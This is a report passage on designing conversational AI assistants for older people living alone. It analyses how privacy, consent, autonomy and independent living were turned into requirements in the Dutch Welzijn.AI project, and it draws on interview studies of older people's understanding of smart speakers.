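# Designing Conversational AI for Older People Living Alone: Privacy, Consent and Autonomy as Requirements

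## What are these assistants, and what does it mean to design them around values?

A conversational assistant is a system that talks with a person by voice or text, on a speaker, phone, screen or robot. Amazon's Alexa is probably the best known. Assistants for older people who live alone keep them company, remind them of medicines and appointments, and alert a relative or nurse when something seems wrong. Alerting others is the difficult part, because software can only detect a change in someone's habits or mood by comparing it with data on their ordinary days. A device sold to help someone therefore also collects a great deal of information about them in their own home.

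Four values are at stake in this setting: privacy, voluntary consent, autonomy and independent living. Van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit (2025), in *Welzijn.AI*, chose these four with a few caregivers and a developer while planning a Dutch chatbot that asks older people how they are doing. An engineer can't build from a value alone. Value sensitive design is a method for turning a value such as privacy into something concrete, such as a switch, a deletion date or a signed agreement.

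### From the microphone to the caregiver's screen

Suppose a woman of 82 says in her kitchen, "My knee kept me awake again."

On a typical smart speaker, the microphone turns sound into a stream of numbers all day, whether or not anyone is using the assistant. A small program on the device compares the latest part of that stream with a wake word, a name such as "Alexa" that opens a conversation. The device normally overwrites the sound and sends nothing on until there is a match, when it starts to record and transmit. A false match, triggered for example by a character's name on television, starts a recording that nobody asked for. Other designs have the person press something instead. The mock-up that van Dijk and colleagues showed to older people had a button for sending a message.

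Next, software turns the speech into text. Welzijn.AI uses Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone can download. The text then goes to a large language model, which generates the assistant's replies based on the conversation. Welzijn.AI uses Llama 3.3, which the developers prompt to build the conversation around the five topics of the EQ-5D-5L, a standard health questionnaire: mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain or discomfort, and mental health. A bad knee falls under pain, so the assistant might ask how much it hurts. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud. Stronger models have come out since, but the steps follow the same order whichever models a developer picks. Transcription errors also still affect every later step. If "my knee kept me awake" is transcribed as "my niece kept me awake", the language model will respond to a complaint about a niece.

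The woman hears a friendly question and may well not realise that Welzijn.AI also analyses and scores her answers. One module analyses the sound and the transcript for signs of mental well-being, such as the pitch of her voice and how well she keeps to a topic. Another condenses her answers on each topic into a score from 1 to 5. A dashboard, still unfinished when van Dijk and colleagues described it, tracks the scores over several conversations to show any decline. Such scores are derived data, meaning information that a system infers from speech, like a mood score or a change in routine, rather than information the speaker states.

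By now one remark about a knee has become a recording, a transcript, a score and perhaps a line on somebody's screen. Each record can be stored on a different machine, such as the speaker itself or a server run by its maker, a cloud company or the care organisation, so deleting one does not delete the others. If the scores drop far enough, the system may send an alert, a message to another person that something may be wrong.

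### Who is involved

The older person who lives with the device is at the centre. Her informal caregivers are the relatives, friends and neighbours who help without pay, and her professional caregivers include nurses, home care workers and family doctors. The device's maker is also involved, and often a care organisation or municipality that buys the device and hands it out. Bystanders are anyone else the device may record, such as a visitor, or the home care worker who talks while she changes a dressing.

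A shortage of care explains much of the interest from buyers. The European Commission's *Demographic transformation in the EU* (2026) reports 3.3 long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over in 2025. In 2019, 46.6% of people in that age group with severe difficulties in personal care or housework said they were not getting the help they needed. Van Dijk and colleagues cite the shortage of care workers as one reason for building their system. But a buyer who wants to save staff hours may want a different product from an older person who wants company. Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*, warn that cost-effectiveness can compete with benefit to the people who use the technology, and that older people and their caregivers may disagree about what counts as a benefit.

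European data protection law classifies the organisations differently, by their role in decisions about personal data. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. These roles don't depend on whose brand is on the device. Suppose a municipality lends out speakers and decides that home care nurses should get a weekly well-being score. The municipality is the controller for that use, and the company that stores the transcripts on its instructions is a processor. If the same company starts using the recordings for its own purposes, in this case to improve its speech recognition, it becomes a controller for that use. One firm can therefore hold both roles at once.

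### Living alone

In the European Union, 32.2% of people over 65 lived alone in 2025, according to EU data reported in RE+D Magazine's *Europe faces a demographic turning point as birth rates fall* (2026). The share is much higher among women than men. Eurostat's *Household composition statistics* (2024) reports that 40.8% of women aged 65 and over were the only adult in their household in 2022, compared with 20.9% of men. Its survey excludes people in care homes and other collective households. The pattern is similar in the United States. Westrick-Payne and Brown's *Living Arrangements by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024* uses Census Bureau survey data to estimate that about 10.4 million women (32%) and 5.4 million men (20%) aged 65 and over live alone.

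The share of people living alone rises further with age. DW's *Germany sees uptick in people living alone* (2025) reports that 34% of Germans over 65 live alone, as do 56% of those aged 85 and over. The share will probably also rise over time. Querin, Bernini and colleagues (2026) project household types across the EU for the next 80 years and find a marked rise in living alone at older ages, especially among women.

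For a designer, living alone matters mainly because nobody else is there to explain a prompt, notice a fault or phone for help after a fall. In a couple, a husband might see that the light on the speaker has been red since Tuesday, or explain that "it's only asking whether Anna may see this". A woman on her own has to work out the prompt herself, and if the device fails silently, there may be nobody to notice. Her daughter, two hours away, may even take the absence of alerts as good news.

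Felber and colleagues draw on 60 interviews from a Swiss project that ran from 2020 to 2024, with people aged 65 or older, professional caregivers and relatives who give care. Caregivers generally expected robots to add to their work because older people would need supervision. One relative said that someone "has to be there as well" to explain the robot. The older people paid little attention to ease of use. The interviewees were giving opinions about robots they imagined in their lives, and some of the older people lived in nursing homes, so the interviews are weak evidence of what happens when someone lives alone in a flat. If the caregivers are right, though, a product that requires a helper to be present is unsuitable for someone who lives alone.

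### What the four values mean

Privacy concerns who gets to know what about a person, and who or what may intrude on her space. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes three conceptions of informational privacy, which lead to different products. If privacy means secrecy, the assistant should collect as little as possible and delete it early, so it erases the recording of the knee remark as soon as it has replied. If privacy means control, the woman decides who gets the pain score, and the assistant needs a database of her choices that she can revise later. If privacy means contextual integrity, information should flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, so the nurse may have the score but the home insurer may not. Van de Poel also mentions that people felt Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was an intrusion on their space even when it was not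 recording. A speaker on a bedside table could easily get the same reaction.

Voluntary consent means that the person agrees to a use of the assistant or her data, knows what she is agreeing to, and is free to refuse. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide informed consent into five parts. The person must be told the likely benefits and harms, understand what she is told, and be competent to decide. Nobody may control or coerce her choice. She must also have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and be able to withdraw at any time. A daughter who has already bought the speaker and plugged it in makes that choice somewhat less free, even if she means well. The legal definition in Europe overlaps with this list but is separate from it.

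Autonomy means making one's own decisions, while independent living means managing at home, with or without help. They are easy to confuse because they often increase or decrease together, but a person can have much of one and little of the other. A woman who cannot dress without a nurse, but decides which nurse comes and when, has considerable autonomy and limited independence. A man who cooks and washes for himself, while his son controls every setting on the assistant, has considerable independence but limited autonomy.

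*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides autonomy into four dimensions: the power to make decisions, the capacity for action, a sense of control, and self-governance in a social setting. Capacity for action means being able to use available resources to reach one's own goals, so it includes much of what this report counts as independent living. But the paper also cites a feminist account in which someone who hands a task to another person still exercises autonomy, provided that the other person carries out her decision. This supports keeping autonomy and independent living separate, because needing help with a task then doesn't mean that a person has lost the power to make decisions about it.

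Designers need the distinction because an assistant can promote one value while undermining the other. An assistant that messages a son whenever his mother comes home late may help her stay in her flat for a few more years. But she may also give up her evening walks to avoid having to explain them.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a method that identifies the values of everyone a technology affects and builds them into it from the start. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Van de Poel dates it from the 1980s, though the earliest example Friedman and colleagues list appeared in 1996. Its premise is that technology is not neutral, because a design makes some activities and values easier to realise and others harder. Friedman and colleagues give the example of video systems that let office workers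 see who is in. Blurring the picture protects the person on camera but gives colleagues less information. Designers face the same choice when they decide whether a caregiver's screen should show only that an older person is up and about, or a full transcript of their conversation at breakfast.

The method combines three kinds of investigation, which inform each other, as an early project on browser cookies (small files that websites store on a visitor's computer) shows. In the conceptual investigation, the researchers worked out what informed consent means online, which produced the five parts above. In a technical investigation, which examines the technology itself, they evaluated two browsers against those parts over five years of development. In 1999, as in 1995, the default was to accept every cookie without telling the user. The researchers then redesigned a browser to show cookies in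 a sidebar as they arrived. Empirical investigations study the people around a technology, and in this project, trials of the redesign led the researchers to revisit their concepts. People who face too many requests grow numb and start to click yes or no by rote, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. This result is relevant to any plan to have a smart speaker ask for consent every week.

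Designers also have to decide whose values to consider. Direct stakeholders use the technology, such as the older person and the nurse who reads the dashboard. Indirect stakeholders do not use it but are affected by it, such as a neighbour whose remarks end up in a transcript. Designers can easily listen to one group and neglect others. Felber and colleagues cite as a success a night-time monitoring system for people with dementia, developed with this method. Professional caregivers accepted it quickly and protested about losing it when the project ended. Their reaction does not establish whether the people being monitored were content with it.

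Researchers disagree more deeply about what a value is. Friedman and colleagues define it as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Van de Poel objects that people can consider bad things important, such as discrimination, and that designers should ask which values there is reason to pursue. This objection matters in practice here. A son may sincerely consider it important to know where his mother is at every hour, and a survey of stakeholders would record that, but it would not follow that the product should tell him.

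Once the values have been chosen, someone has to translate them into design requirements. Van de Poel does this with a values hierarchy of three levels. The top level is the value, such as privacy. The middle level is a norm, which states what respect for the value involves in a particular context, for example "no one listens unasked". The bottom level is the design requirement, such as a cut-off switch that disconnects the microphone. An engineer can build the switch, and a tester can check whether any sound gets through when it is off, but "privacy" is too abstract to build or test directly. The same norm may call for several requirements, and some of them apply to the service around the product, such as a rule that staff never open the microphone remotely unless the resident has accepted the call. This report uses the term value requirement for any concrete property of the product or service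 that serves a named value.

Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking which value an existing feature serves. The microphone cut-off serves privacy, and arguably autonomy as well, since the woman herself decides when to use it. A camera that happened to come with the tablet may serve no value, which is a good reason to remove it.

The hierarchy does not resolve conflicts between values. If a woman falls in the bathroom while the microphone is off, she cannot call for help by voice, so a requirement that serves privacy works against independent living. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such a conflict: weigh the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or invent something that avoids the conflict. A separate alarm button that works while the microphone is off would be a modest example of the last.

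When none of these is enough, or the parties disagree about the values themselves, Felber and colleagues suggest that people commit to a reason they are willing to stand behind, such as how easily they could reverse the decision. They think it reasonable to give older people's values precedence because older people are the main intended users. Negotiation alone could easily put other people's values first. Van de Poel points out that a compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful stakeholders, and in home care those are likely to be the people who choose and pay for the device.

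## How are values turned into a list of requirements?

Van de Poel's hierarchy doesn't specify who should translate values into requirements, or how a team with limited money decides what to build first. Van Dijk and colleagues addressed both questions for Welzijn.AI in a single session with four people. The study is tiny, but they published the story the group started from, the list it ended with and much of the disagreement in between, so readers can follow each step and see where it might have gone differently.

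The session was one of three evaluations. The researchers also interviewed six experts, including a family doctor and a clinical psychologist, and showed a mock-up to 20 older people. All three evaluations belong to the first two phases of the CEHRES roadmap, a five-phase plan for developing digital health tools. In those phases, a team studies the setting in which people will use the tool and then turns their values into requirements. In the other three, the team designs the tool, launches it and evaluates how people actually use it.

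### Ms. A and the stairs

In the session, a geriatrics specialist took the role of professional caregiver and a computer scientist took the role of developer. A representative of the Dutch association for informal caregivers and a robotics student stood in for informal caregivers. The group began by writing short stories about an older person and the system's monitoring function.

The geriatrics specialist wrote about Ms. A, who lives alone in a second-floor flat. She goes for short strolls with her walker, shops every other day and is usually out for about an hour. When she gets home, she checks in with her robot. One day she is away for two hours because she spent one of them sitting in front of the stairs, afraid to climb them. The robot asks what happened, whether she fell and how the walk went. After two to three hours, it warns a contact.

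One informal caregiver wrote about a 35-year-old son who lives far from his mother and worries that she will fall. A robot notifies him when her patterns change, and he phones her. The developer wrote a short dialogue in which Mr. Doe greets a robot called Wiebert. The robot analyses his speech and asks whether he has been out in the sun yet.

The participants then divided imaginary dollars over the stories, 100 each. Ms. A's story received 130, the son's 100 and Mr. Doe's 60. (These add up to 290, which fits neither three voters nor four, and van Dijk and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

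The vote mattered because the group drew its four values, by consensus, from the winning story alone. The published account does not give the group's reasoning, but it can probably be inferred from the story. Ms. A wants to keep going out and to stay in her upstairs flat, which is independent living. She chose to wait at the stairs, which is a matter of autonomy. The warning tells somebody that she came home late, which concerns privacy, and she may not have agreed to that beforehand, which concerns consent.

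Another story could have led to other values. Wiebert analyses Mr. Doe's speech during small talk, so honesty about what the system is doing would have been an obvious candidate. Ms. A's story doesn't mention speech analysis, although it is one of Welzijn.AI's main functions.

### Dividing a hundred dollars

Next, the group listed 18 requirements that would serve the four values or resolve conflicts between them: nine about the technology, six about its surroundings and three about the user. Some are practical, such as Wi-Fi, a power outlet and a long battery life. Each participant then ranked the requirements alone with the Hundred Dollar Method, which van Dijk and colleagues took from a textbook on software requirements by Leffingwell and Widrig.

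In this method, each person divides 100 imaginary dollars among the options, giving more to those that matter more to them. The organiser then adds up the amounts each option received. Because the money is limited, nobody can call everything essential, which is easy to do when rating requirements one at a time. The amounts also show how strong a preference is. If someone gives $40 to one option and $10 to the next, the organiser can see how large the gap is, which ranking them first and second wouldn't show.

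The totals can mislead, though. Suppose one participant gives $40 to an off switch and the other three give it nothing, while each of the four gives $9 to a help desk. The switch wins by $40 to $36, even though only one person gave it any money. Van Dijk and colleagues also looked for consensus, counting a requirement as agreed if everyone had given it more than zero. In this example, only the help desk would pass that test. But the test is lenient, because a single dollar from each person is enough.

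The table shows ten of the 18 requirements, the values van Dijk and colleagues linked them to, and how participants' views on each one differed.

| Value requirement | Values it serves | How the four participants divided |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data storage | Privacy | All funded it, the developer most heavily |
| Gradual flow of the conversation | Autonomy, independent living | All funded it |
| Help desk | Autonomy, independent living | All funded it |
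| Demo, test and practice session | Autonomy, independent living | All funded it |
| Periodic consent | Voluntary consent | The developer and professional caregiver gave it much more than one informal caregiver, who gave nothing |
| On-off button | Autonomy, voluntary consent, privacy | The developer gave nothing, and one or more caregivers gave much more |
| Agreements on access to data | Privacy | The developer gave nothing, and one or more caregivers gave much more |
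| Robust, portable design | Independent living | Both informal caregivers funded it, and the other two gave nothing |
| Automatic shutdown when several people are present | Privacy | Only the professional caregiver funded it |
| Speech recognition | Autonomy, independent living | The informal caregivers valued it more than the others did |

Two of the four agreed items, the help desk and the practice session, are services that an organisation has to staff for as long as people use the product. Ongoing support makes sense for people who live alone. The agreement on practice sessions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list had only three requirements about the user, which made agreement likely, and van Dijk and colleagues singled out the one with the highest total.

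The middle column also involves judgement. In the first version of the paper, van Dijk and colleagues linked periodic consent to both privacy and voluntary consent, but in the second they linked it only to voluntary consent. Both links are defensible, but a team that counts how many requirements serve each value will get different results from the two versions.

### Reading the zeros

The developer spent heavily on safe storage and periodic consent, and gave nothing to the off switch or to agreements on who may see the data. A zero can have explanations other than indifference. A computer scientist might assume that every device has an off switch and see no need to spend scarce dollars on it, or might regard access agreements as a job for the care organisation's lawyers. The method doesn't record the reasons for the amounts. If a project manager later treats the totals as a budget, a feature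 that everyone took for granted may get no money and never be built.

In any case, the developer's choices leave a gap in Ms. A's privacy protection. Secure storage keeps strangers away from her data, but it doesn't stop a son who has a password from reading more than she would like. Preventing that requires an agreement on access, which the developer left others to pay for.

One of the two informal caregivers allocated nothing to periodic consent. Only the first version of the paper reports this zero; the second notes only that the two caregivers diverged. Neither version identifies whether the person was the association's representative or the student. One possible explanation is that repeated questions can be a nuisance, as Friedman and colleagues found with cookies. A less innocent one is that relatives who receive alerts risk losing them each time the system asks the older person for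 consent again. With only one person and no recorded reason, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

The professional caregiver was the only participant to fund an automatic shutdown for when several people are present. Nurses and home care workers are often the second person in the room, so they have an interest in this feature. The other participants may not have pictured themselves as bystanders.

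The group started from a story about a warning, yet none of the 18 requirements covers when the system should send one, who should receive it, or whether Ms. A can stop it by saying that she is fine. An engineer working from this list would have to make up those rules alone. In separate interviews by van Dijk and colleagues, two experts questioned how the system would decide what counts as a deviation from normal and who should act on a warning.

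### From a phrase to something a tester can check

Most items on the list are short phrases, and someone still has to turn them into statements specific enough to test a product against. "Safe data storage" does not specify who must be unable to read the data, and "speech recognition" does not specify how accurate it has to be. In Van de Poel's terms, these items fall somewhere between norms and design requirements.

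A follow-up study shows what this might involve for speech recognition. For *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers aged 65 or over from a geriatrics outpatient clinic talk to the working chatbot for five to ten minutes each, with an experimenter standing by to help. They then tested eight speech recognition models on the recordings. Ignoring punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "uh", the best model made about 6 errors per 100 words, compared with about 3 on recordings of older Dutch people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. A slimmed-down version of the model made about 8 errors per 100 words in the conversations but took 1.4 seconds per remark instead of 3.4.

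A team can use figures like these to write a requirement such as "at most 8 errors per 100 words, and a transcript within two seconds, for speakers over 65". Whoever sets the numbers still has to choose between accuracy and speed, and an older person who dislikes long silences may choose differently from a clinician who wants exact answers.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. One participant answered *gaat wel*, roughly "it's okay", and an older model transcribed this as a sentence thanking viewers for watching. Two misheard words barely affect an average over eleven minutes of speech, but here they were the person's whole answer. A careful team would add a second limit for short answers, or have the assistant repeat what it heard before it scores anything. The study had only 199 short segments of speech, so its figures are at best a starting point for setting such limits.

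### What the twenty older people were asked

No older people helped choose the four values or the 18 requirements. Van Dijk and colleagues separately consulted a panel of 20 older people, with a mean age of 83.2, all from nursing homes in the south-west of the Netherlands. The panel looked at a static mock-up of the app showing real conversations and responded to statements about it on a five-point scale.

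Of the responses, 64% were positive about accessibility and 59% about trust, but only 44% about comprehensibility and 42% about satisfaction. People liked the font size and contrast but had trouble understanding the icons.

The 44% is a share of 160 answers, eight from each person, not the share of the panel who understood the app. Van Dijk and colleagues counted only clear agreement as positive (or clear disagreement, where the statement was negative), so an answer of "neither agree nor disagree" lowered the score as much as an unfavourable one. Some of the eight statements are also not really about understanding. A person could understand the app and still reject "I think that I will use this system frequently", for example. The figure suggests that the design puzzled people, but it does not show how many.

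The panel also ranked seven traits they might want in such a system, with seven points for first place and one for last. Responding with empathy came first with 101 points, followed by a distinctive personality with 88. Transparency came sixth with 65, ahead only of natural cues such as fillers and emoticons.

Transparency's rank of sixth out of seven doesn't show that older people don't mind what happens to their data, though a developer could easily read it that way. When van Dijk and colleagues describe their method, their example of transparency is admitting errors. When they discuss the result, their example is being able to state what the system does with the data, which is a different matter. The gap is also smaller than "sixth of seven" suggests. Transparency's average place works out at 4.75, where random ranking would give 4, and even empathy averaged only about third. No survey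 item covered privacy, consent, recording or an off switch, so the panel provides no evidence for or against the requirements that the four other people had chosen.

The session's list includes "limited human-likeness", which may conflict with the older people's priorities, since they put empathy and personality at the top. The two might be compatible, because a designer could give the assistant a warm manner and still have it state plainly that it is a machine. But the four participants and the panel never met, so nobody worked this out with them.

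The setting also limits the panel's value. Nursing home residents have staff nearby, while Ms. A lives alone and could want something quite different from a check-in or a warning.

Van Dijk and colleagues describe their three evaluations as expert panels of the kind that software engineers run, not as experiments. Participants consented verbally and could withdraw, but there was no separate ethical review. The researchers argue that developers need many quick rounds of feedback, and that large samples and protocols are poorly suited to this. That is reasonable, as long as the later rounds happen and include the people the earlier ones left out.

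### Whose values count?

In interviews by Felber and colleagues, only the older people brought up the discomfort of wearing a monitoring device in public, presumably because their caregivers would never have to wear one. A list of requirements drawn up by caregivers on older people's behalf could easily omit one such as "looks like an ordinary watch".

Stand-ins do consider the interests of the people they care for, however. Felber and colleagues also cite a review of caregivers' views on assistive robots, which found that caregivers thought more about benefits to the people in their care than to themselves, and often worried about those people's privacy. In the Welzijn.AI session, too, it was the caregivers who paid for the off switch. Recruiting the people concerned also takes time, and a frail person of 85 may not want to spend an afternoon ranking features such as battery life. These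 are good reasons to include caregivers as well, but they don't justify leaving older people out.

The project that funded the session reached much the same conclusion. Its manual for group discussions about values in medical AI, Patiëntenfederatie Nederland's *Toolkit participatieve waardendialogen AI-gedreven medtech* (2025), requires at least a patient or client, a care professional and a developer to take part. The Welzijn.AI session did not meet this requirement because it lacked a patient or client, the person who would live with the device.

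*Stakeholder Engagement for the Design of Generative AI Tools* (Demiris, 2024) describes an American project on loneliness among older people living alone. The project invited older adults to co-design a tool built on a large language model, including its functions and purposes. Discussions about transparency and disclosure shaped how the team built the tool. The Dutch panel, by contrast, ranked transparency low. People may care more about transparency once they have a say in what the system is for.

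Involving older people may still not be enough if someone else has already decided what problem the technology should solve. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues, 2026) observes that current approaches largely start from perceived problems of the sector, such as staff shortages. In the Welzijn.AI session, every story had to be about monitoring, so nobody could propose a version that keeps Ms. A company and reports nothing to anyone.

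Researchers also disagree about where the list of values should come from. Some start with a fixed set and refine it for the setting, while others let the values emerge from the people involved, as the Welzijn.AI group did. Felber and colleagues note that a fixed list may miss what matters locally and stay too abstract, while the open approach works only if everyone relevant takes part and the team captures all their values. The Welzijn.AI group did not meet that condition, because it had only four participants and none was an older person. Patiëntenfederatie Nederland's manual combines the two approaches. It starts from seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group drew up, including human autonomy, privacy and accountability, and participants then discuss what each means for the product. With this method, the Welzijn.AI group would at least have discussed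 fairness and accountability, which are not among its four values.

### How are conflicts settled?

Critics also object that value sensitive design identifies conflicts between values without providing a way to resolve them. The Hundred Dollar Method doesn't fill this gap, because the dollars measure what people would pay for first rather than moral weight. If four people give $5 in total to periodic consent, this shows that they would rather build other things, but it doesn't justify a system that skips asking.

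The difficulty is greater if some values have no common measure. Felber and colleagues argue that this is often so, and their interviews include an example close to the situation of someone living alone. A professional caregiver resented spending so much time measuring blood pressure and weight, and wondered whether a nurse had to do it. An older person living at home replied, in effect, that "those are the few contacts you still have with a human being". It's hard to say how many minutes of a nurse's time equal one conversation, and a vote in dollars would produce a number without answering that question.

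Value sensitive design addresses this disagreement partly by describing it more precisely. Friedman and Hendry, whom Felber and colleagues follow here, reserve the word "trade-off" for cases where designing for one value reduces support for another. They prefer the word "tension" because it keeps the team looking for a solution that leaves both values intact. In the example of the nurse, a device could take the measurements while the organisation commits to spending the saved time with the client, perhaps on exercise. Both parties can accept this without agreeing on which value matters more. But the client is worse off if the organisation later cuts the visit, so the commitment has to be a requirement on the service.

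Designers can also postpone the decision and keep the product easy to change. People's values shift, and software is usually easier to alter than hardware. A son who insists on daily reports may lose interest after three quiet months, and then somebody should be able to switch the reports off. Felber and colleagues note a limit to this approach, since sometimes nobody's values change, or they change in a way that creates a new conflict.

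Some researchers would use an ethical theory, such as care ethics, to decide which value comes first. Felber and colleagues object that the choice of theory can be as arbitrary as the choice of value, and that it may again push aside what older people want. Others propose measurable indicators of how a technology affects each value. These can show, for example, that an assistant reduces visits by a fifth, but not whether visits should matter more than safety.

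Felber and colleagues' own answer, that people commit to a reason they are willing to stand behind, has a similar weakness. The parties may commit to different reasons, and someone must then choose between them. Felber and colleagues would give older people precedence, and they ask designers to explain their reasoning and monitor the results so that they can revise the decision. They acknowledge that their argument is theoretical and still needs testing. Research on a related approach, responsible research and innovation, is limited, but they cite studies in which economic values such as lower costs took priority over the others. Even a team with good intentions can struggle to incorporate everyone's wishes. *Spoken conversational agents for older adults* (2021) describes an earlier Dutch assistant whose designers report this difficulty, although discussions with different stakeholders preceded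 each of its three usability studies.

### More formal procedures

Patiëntenfederatie Nederland addresses some of these problems with a discussion game that replaces dollars with T-shirt sizes. Participants mark each value or solution as small, medium, large or extra large, and unlike with a fixed budget, they can mark several as extra large. The organisers record who gave which size and why. Such a record would have included the developer's reason for giving the off switch zero.

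The discussion ends with two lists, one of what the next version must include and one of what it may include. These suit consent and off switches better than a single ranking does. A team could first put the non-negotiable requirements on the "must" list, as with Van de Poel's idea of setting a minimum for each value, and use dollars only to rank the rest. After the developers finish, the group meets again to check whether the requirements have been met and whether new conflicts have appeared.

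If the participants cannot agree, the manual suggests holding another session with experts, adding more representatives, or consulting the wider groups they speak for, possibly with a vote. If a trade-off remains unacceptable, the team can drop the function or stop the project. The Hundred Dollar Method has no such option, because participants must allocate every dollar to something that will be built.

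IEEE 7000, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, describes a similar process for systems of any kind. An organisation describes how and where people will use the system, works with those affected to identify the values at stake, and ranks those values. It then derives what the standard calls ethical value requirements, and from these the technical and organisational requirements for the system. The design team treats a threat to a value much as a safety engineer treats a hazard, by assessing the risk and choosing a control.

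IEEE 7000 is more demanding than the Welzijn.AI session in two ways. It requires the team to examine the system through ethical theories about consequences, character and duty, so a value can get on the list even if no participant raises it. It also requires records that link each requirement to a value. For Ms. A, a question about duty might have been whether she was owed a chance to answer before the system contacted anyone, and the answer could have become the missing requirement on alerts. This process takes more time and paperwork than an afternoon with four people, which a small developer may find hard to manage. Because the standard specifies a process and sets no limits for the product, two companies could both follow it correctly and still give Ms. A different amounts of time before the warning goes out.

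## What do older people living alone understand and want?

Four people drew up the Welzijn.AI requirements, and they had to guess what Ms. A would want. Researchers can ask someone like her, but her answer will depend on how she thinks the device works. If she believes that a speaker doesn't send her words to anyone, her saying "I don't mind what it hears" doesn't mean she would be happy for a technician at the manufacturer to hear them too. Researchers get a clearer answer when they specify who would receive which information, and they can use the theory of contextual integrity to do this.

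### The five parts of an information flow

Analysts using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describe a flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, such as confidentiality. They use this description to check whether the flow fits the norms of its setting.

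Suppose a woman tells her home care nurse that her knee keeps her awake, and expects the nurse to use this only for her care. The woman is both sender and subject, the nurse is the recipient, the information is a health complaint, and the condition is confidentiality. Changing a single parameter can break the norm. Her landlord would be the wrong recipient. If she mentions her neighbour's drinking instead, the subject is someone who isn't there to object. If the nurse is allowed to pass the remark on to a mattress company, the condition has changed, though the other parameters have not.

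Consent is only one possible condition on a flow of information, so tapping "I agree" does not by itself make the flow appropriate. A flow is also not wrong merely because it is new. For example, no settled norm covers a smart speaker that messages a daughter when her mother sounds low. Under the theory, designers should ask whether such a message serves the purposes and values of the setting, which here is care within a family.

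### Sorting cards in New York

In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) turned the five parameters into a card-sorting interview. They recruited four women and one man, aged 62 to 85, who lived alone in New York, and sought people from groups that use less technology. Each participant had an Echo Show, Amazon's smart speaker with a screen, at home for at least five weeks before the interview.

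The interviews took place by phone or video during the COVID-19 pandemic, years before the paper came out. Participants were therefore talking about an older Alexa that did not run on a large language model. Isolation may also have made a talking device more welcome than it would be today.

The deck had 27 cards: one sender (the participant), four recipients, four types of information and 18 conditions. The recipients were the participant's doctor, an Amazon employee, a contractor paid by Amazon, and the company behind an app the participant had used, such as Spotify. The interviewer first asked participants who each recipient was and what they did. Participants then judged whether it would be appropriate to send each type of information to a recipient through Alexa. Finally, they reconsidered some answers under new conditions, such as the recipient keeping the information confidential or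 selling it.

The table shows how many participants found each flow appropriate. Only three of them judged the flows to app companies.

| Type of information | To their doctor | To an Amazon employee or contractor | To an app company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire from the doctor | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Questions they had asked Alexa | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| A list of their interests, based on their use of Alexa | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
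| The times at which they had used Alexa | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

The participants' willingness to share depended on both the information and the recipient, so a single privacy setting from "low" to "high" could not represent their preferences. All five would send the health answers to their doctor, and none would send them to Amazon. But four were content for Amazon to have the questions they had asked Alexa, while only one, with reservations, would share those with her doctor. A woman of 85 said she might be on a dating site and not want her doctor to know.

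Seven of the 24 approvals came with doubts or conditions, and a new condition could reverse an answer. The man at first objected to Amazon knowing when he used Alexa. After the interviewer suggested that the information might help Amazon improve the product, he accepted, provided he got "a chance to say yes or no". The suggestion was rather favourable, and he might still have objected if it had been about advertising. A woman of 82 did not want to send information to her doctor through Alexa because she thought the doctor would have to listen to it, but she approved of sending the same information in writing.

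### Who did they think was listening?

All five were unsure how Alexa worked and who could see their data. None of them thought of Amazon employees as people who develop or monitor Alexa. Most thought of Amazon as a company that delivers parcels, an impression that the many delivery vans during the pandemic may have strengthened. The woman who mentioned the dating site ran her own website and had the most computer experience of the five. She was confident that Amazon's staff would know what she bought but could not hear her at home. Cuadra and colleagues point out that some employees must have access to what people say to Alexa.

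The interviewer cleared this up before the sorting began by explaining that an Amazon employee could be a computer scientist who programs Alexa. The approvals in the table therefore came from people who had just learned who the recipient was.

Explaining something to participants was not always enough. The researchers had told them at the start that the research team could see their usage logs, and had discussed the logs with them in earlier interviews, but some participants still did not mention this when asked who could see their information. Participants also had trouble telling Alexa apart from other companies' apps. One woman blamed Alexa for not playing the song she wanted, when the cause was a limit on Spotify's free version.

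Participants generally treated the device as the recipient of their information. Cuadra and colleagues regard it as a medium, like a telephone, with Amazon and the app developers as the recipients. The distinction mattered most for the youngest participant, a woman of 62 who had grown very attached to her Echo. She decorated it with white stones and a flower, wished it good morning and good night nearly every day, and trusted it to watch over her in case she sleepwalked. An off switch would offer her little protection, because she was afraid the device would never work again if she unplugged it, even though the researchers had assured her that it would.

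She also preferred asking the Echo questions to asking her family, because it did not judge her and she did not want to look "crazy". The researchers controlled the accounts in this study, but in an ordinary household anyone with the password to the Amazon account can look up what people have asked. Relatives may share that password just to save on deliveries, and they could then see her questions and judge her for them.

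### What people ask for when they design the device

People can also show what they want by inventing a device. *They Make Us Old Before We're Old* (So, Estrada and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-day workshop with 13 people with an average age of 70, held at a senior centre in the Tenderloin, a San Francisco neighbourhood with high rates of poverty. Participants imagined a talking device that asks about their health, reports to their doctor and keeps them company, then used craft materials to build changes to it. Two of the three groups chose to design for someone living alone, though the paper does not report how many participants lived alone.

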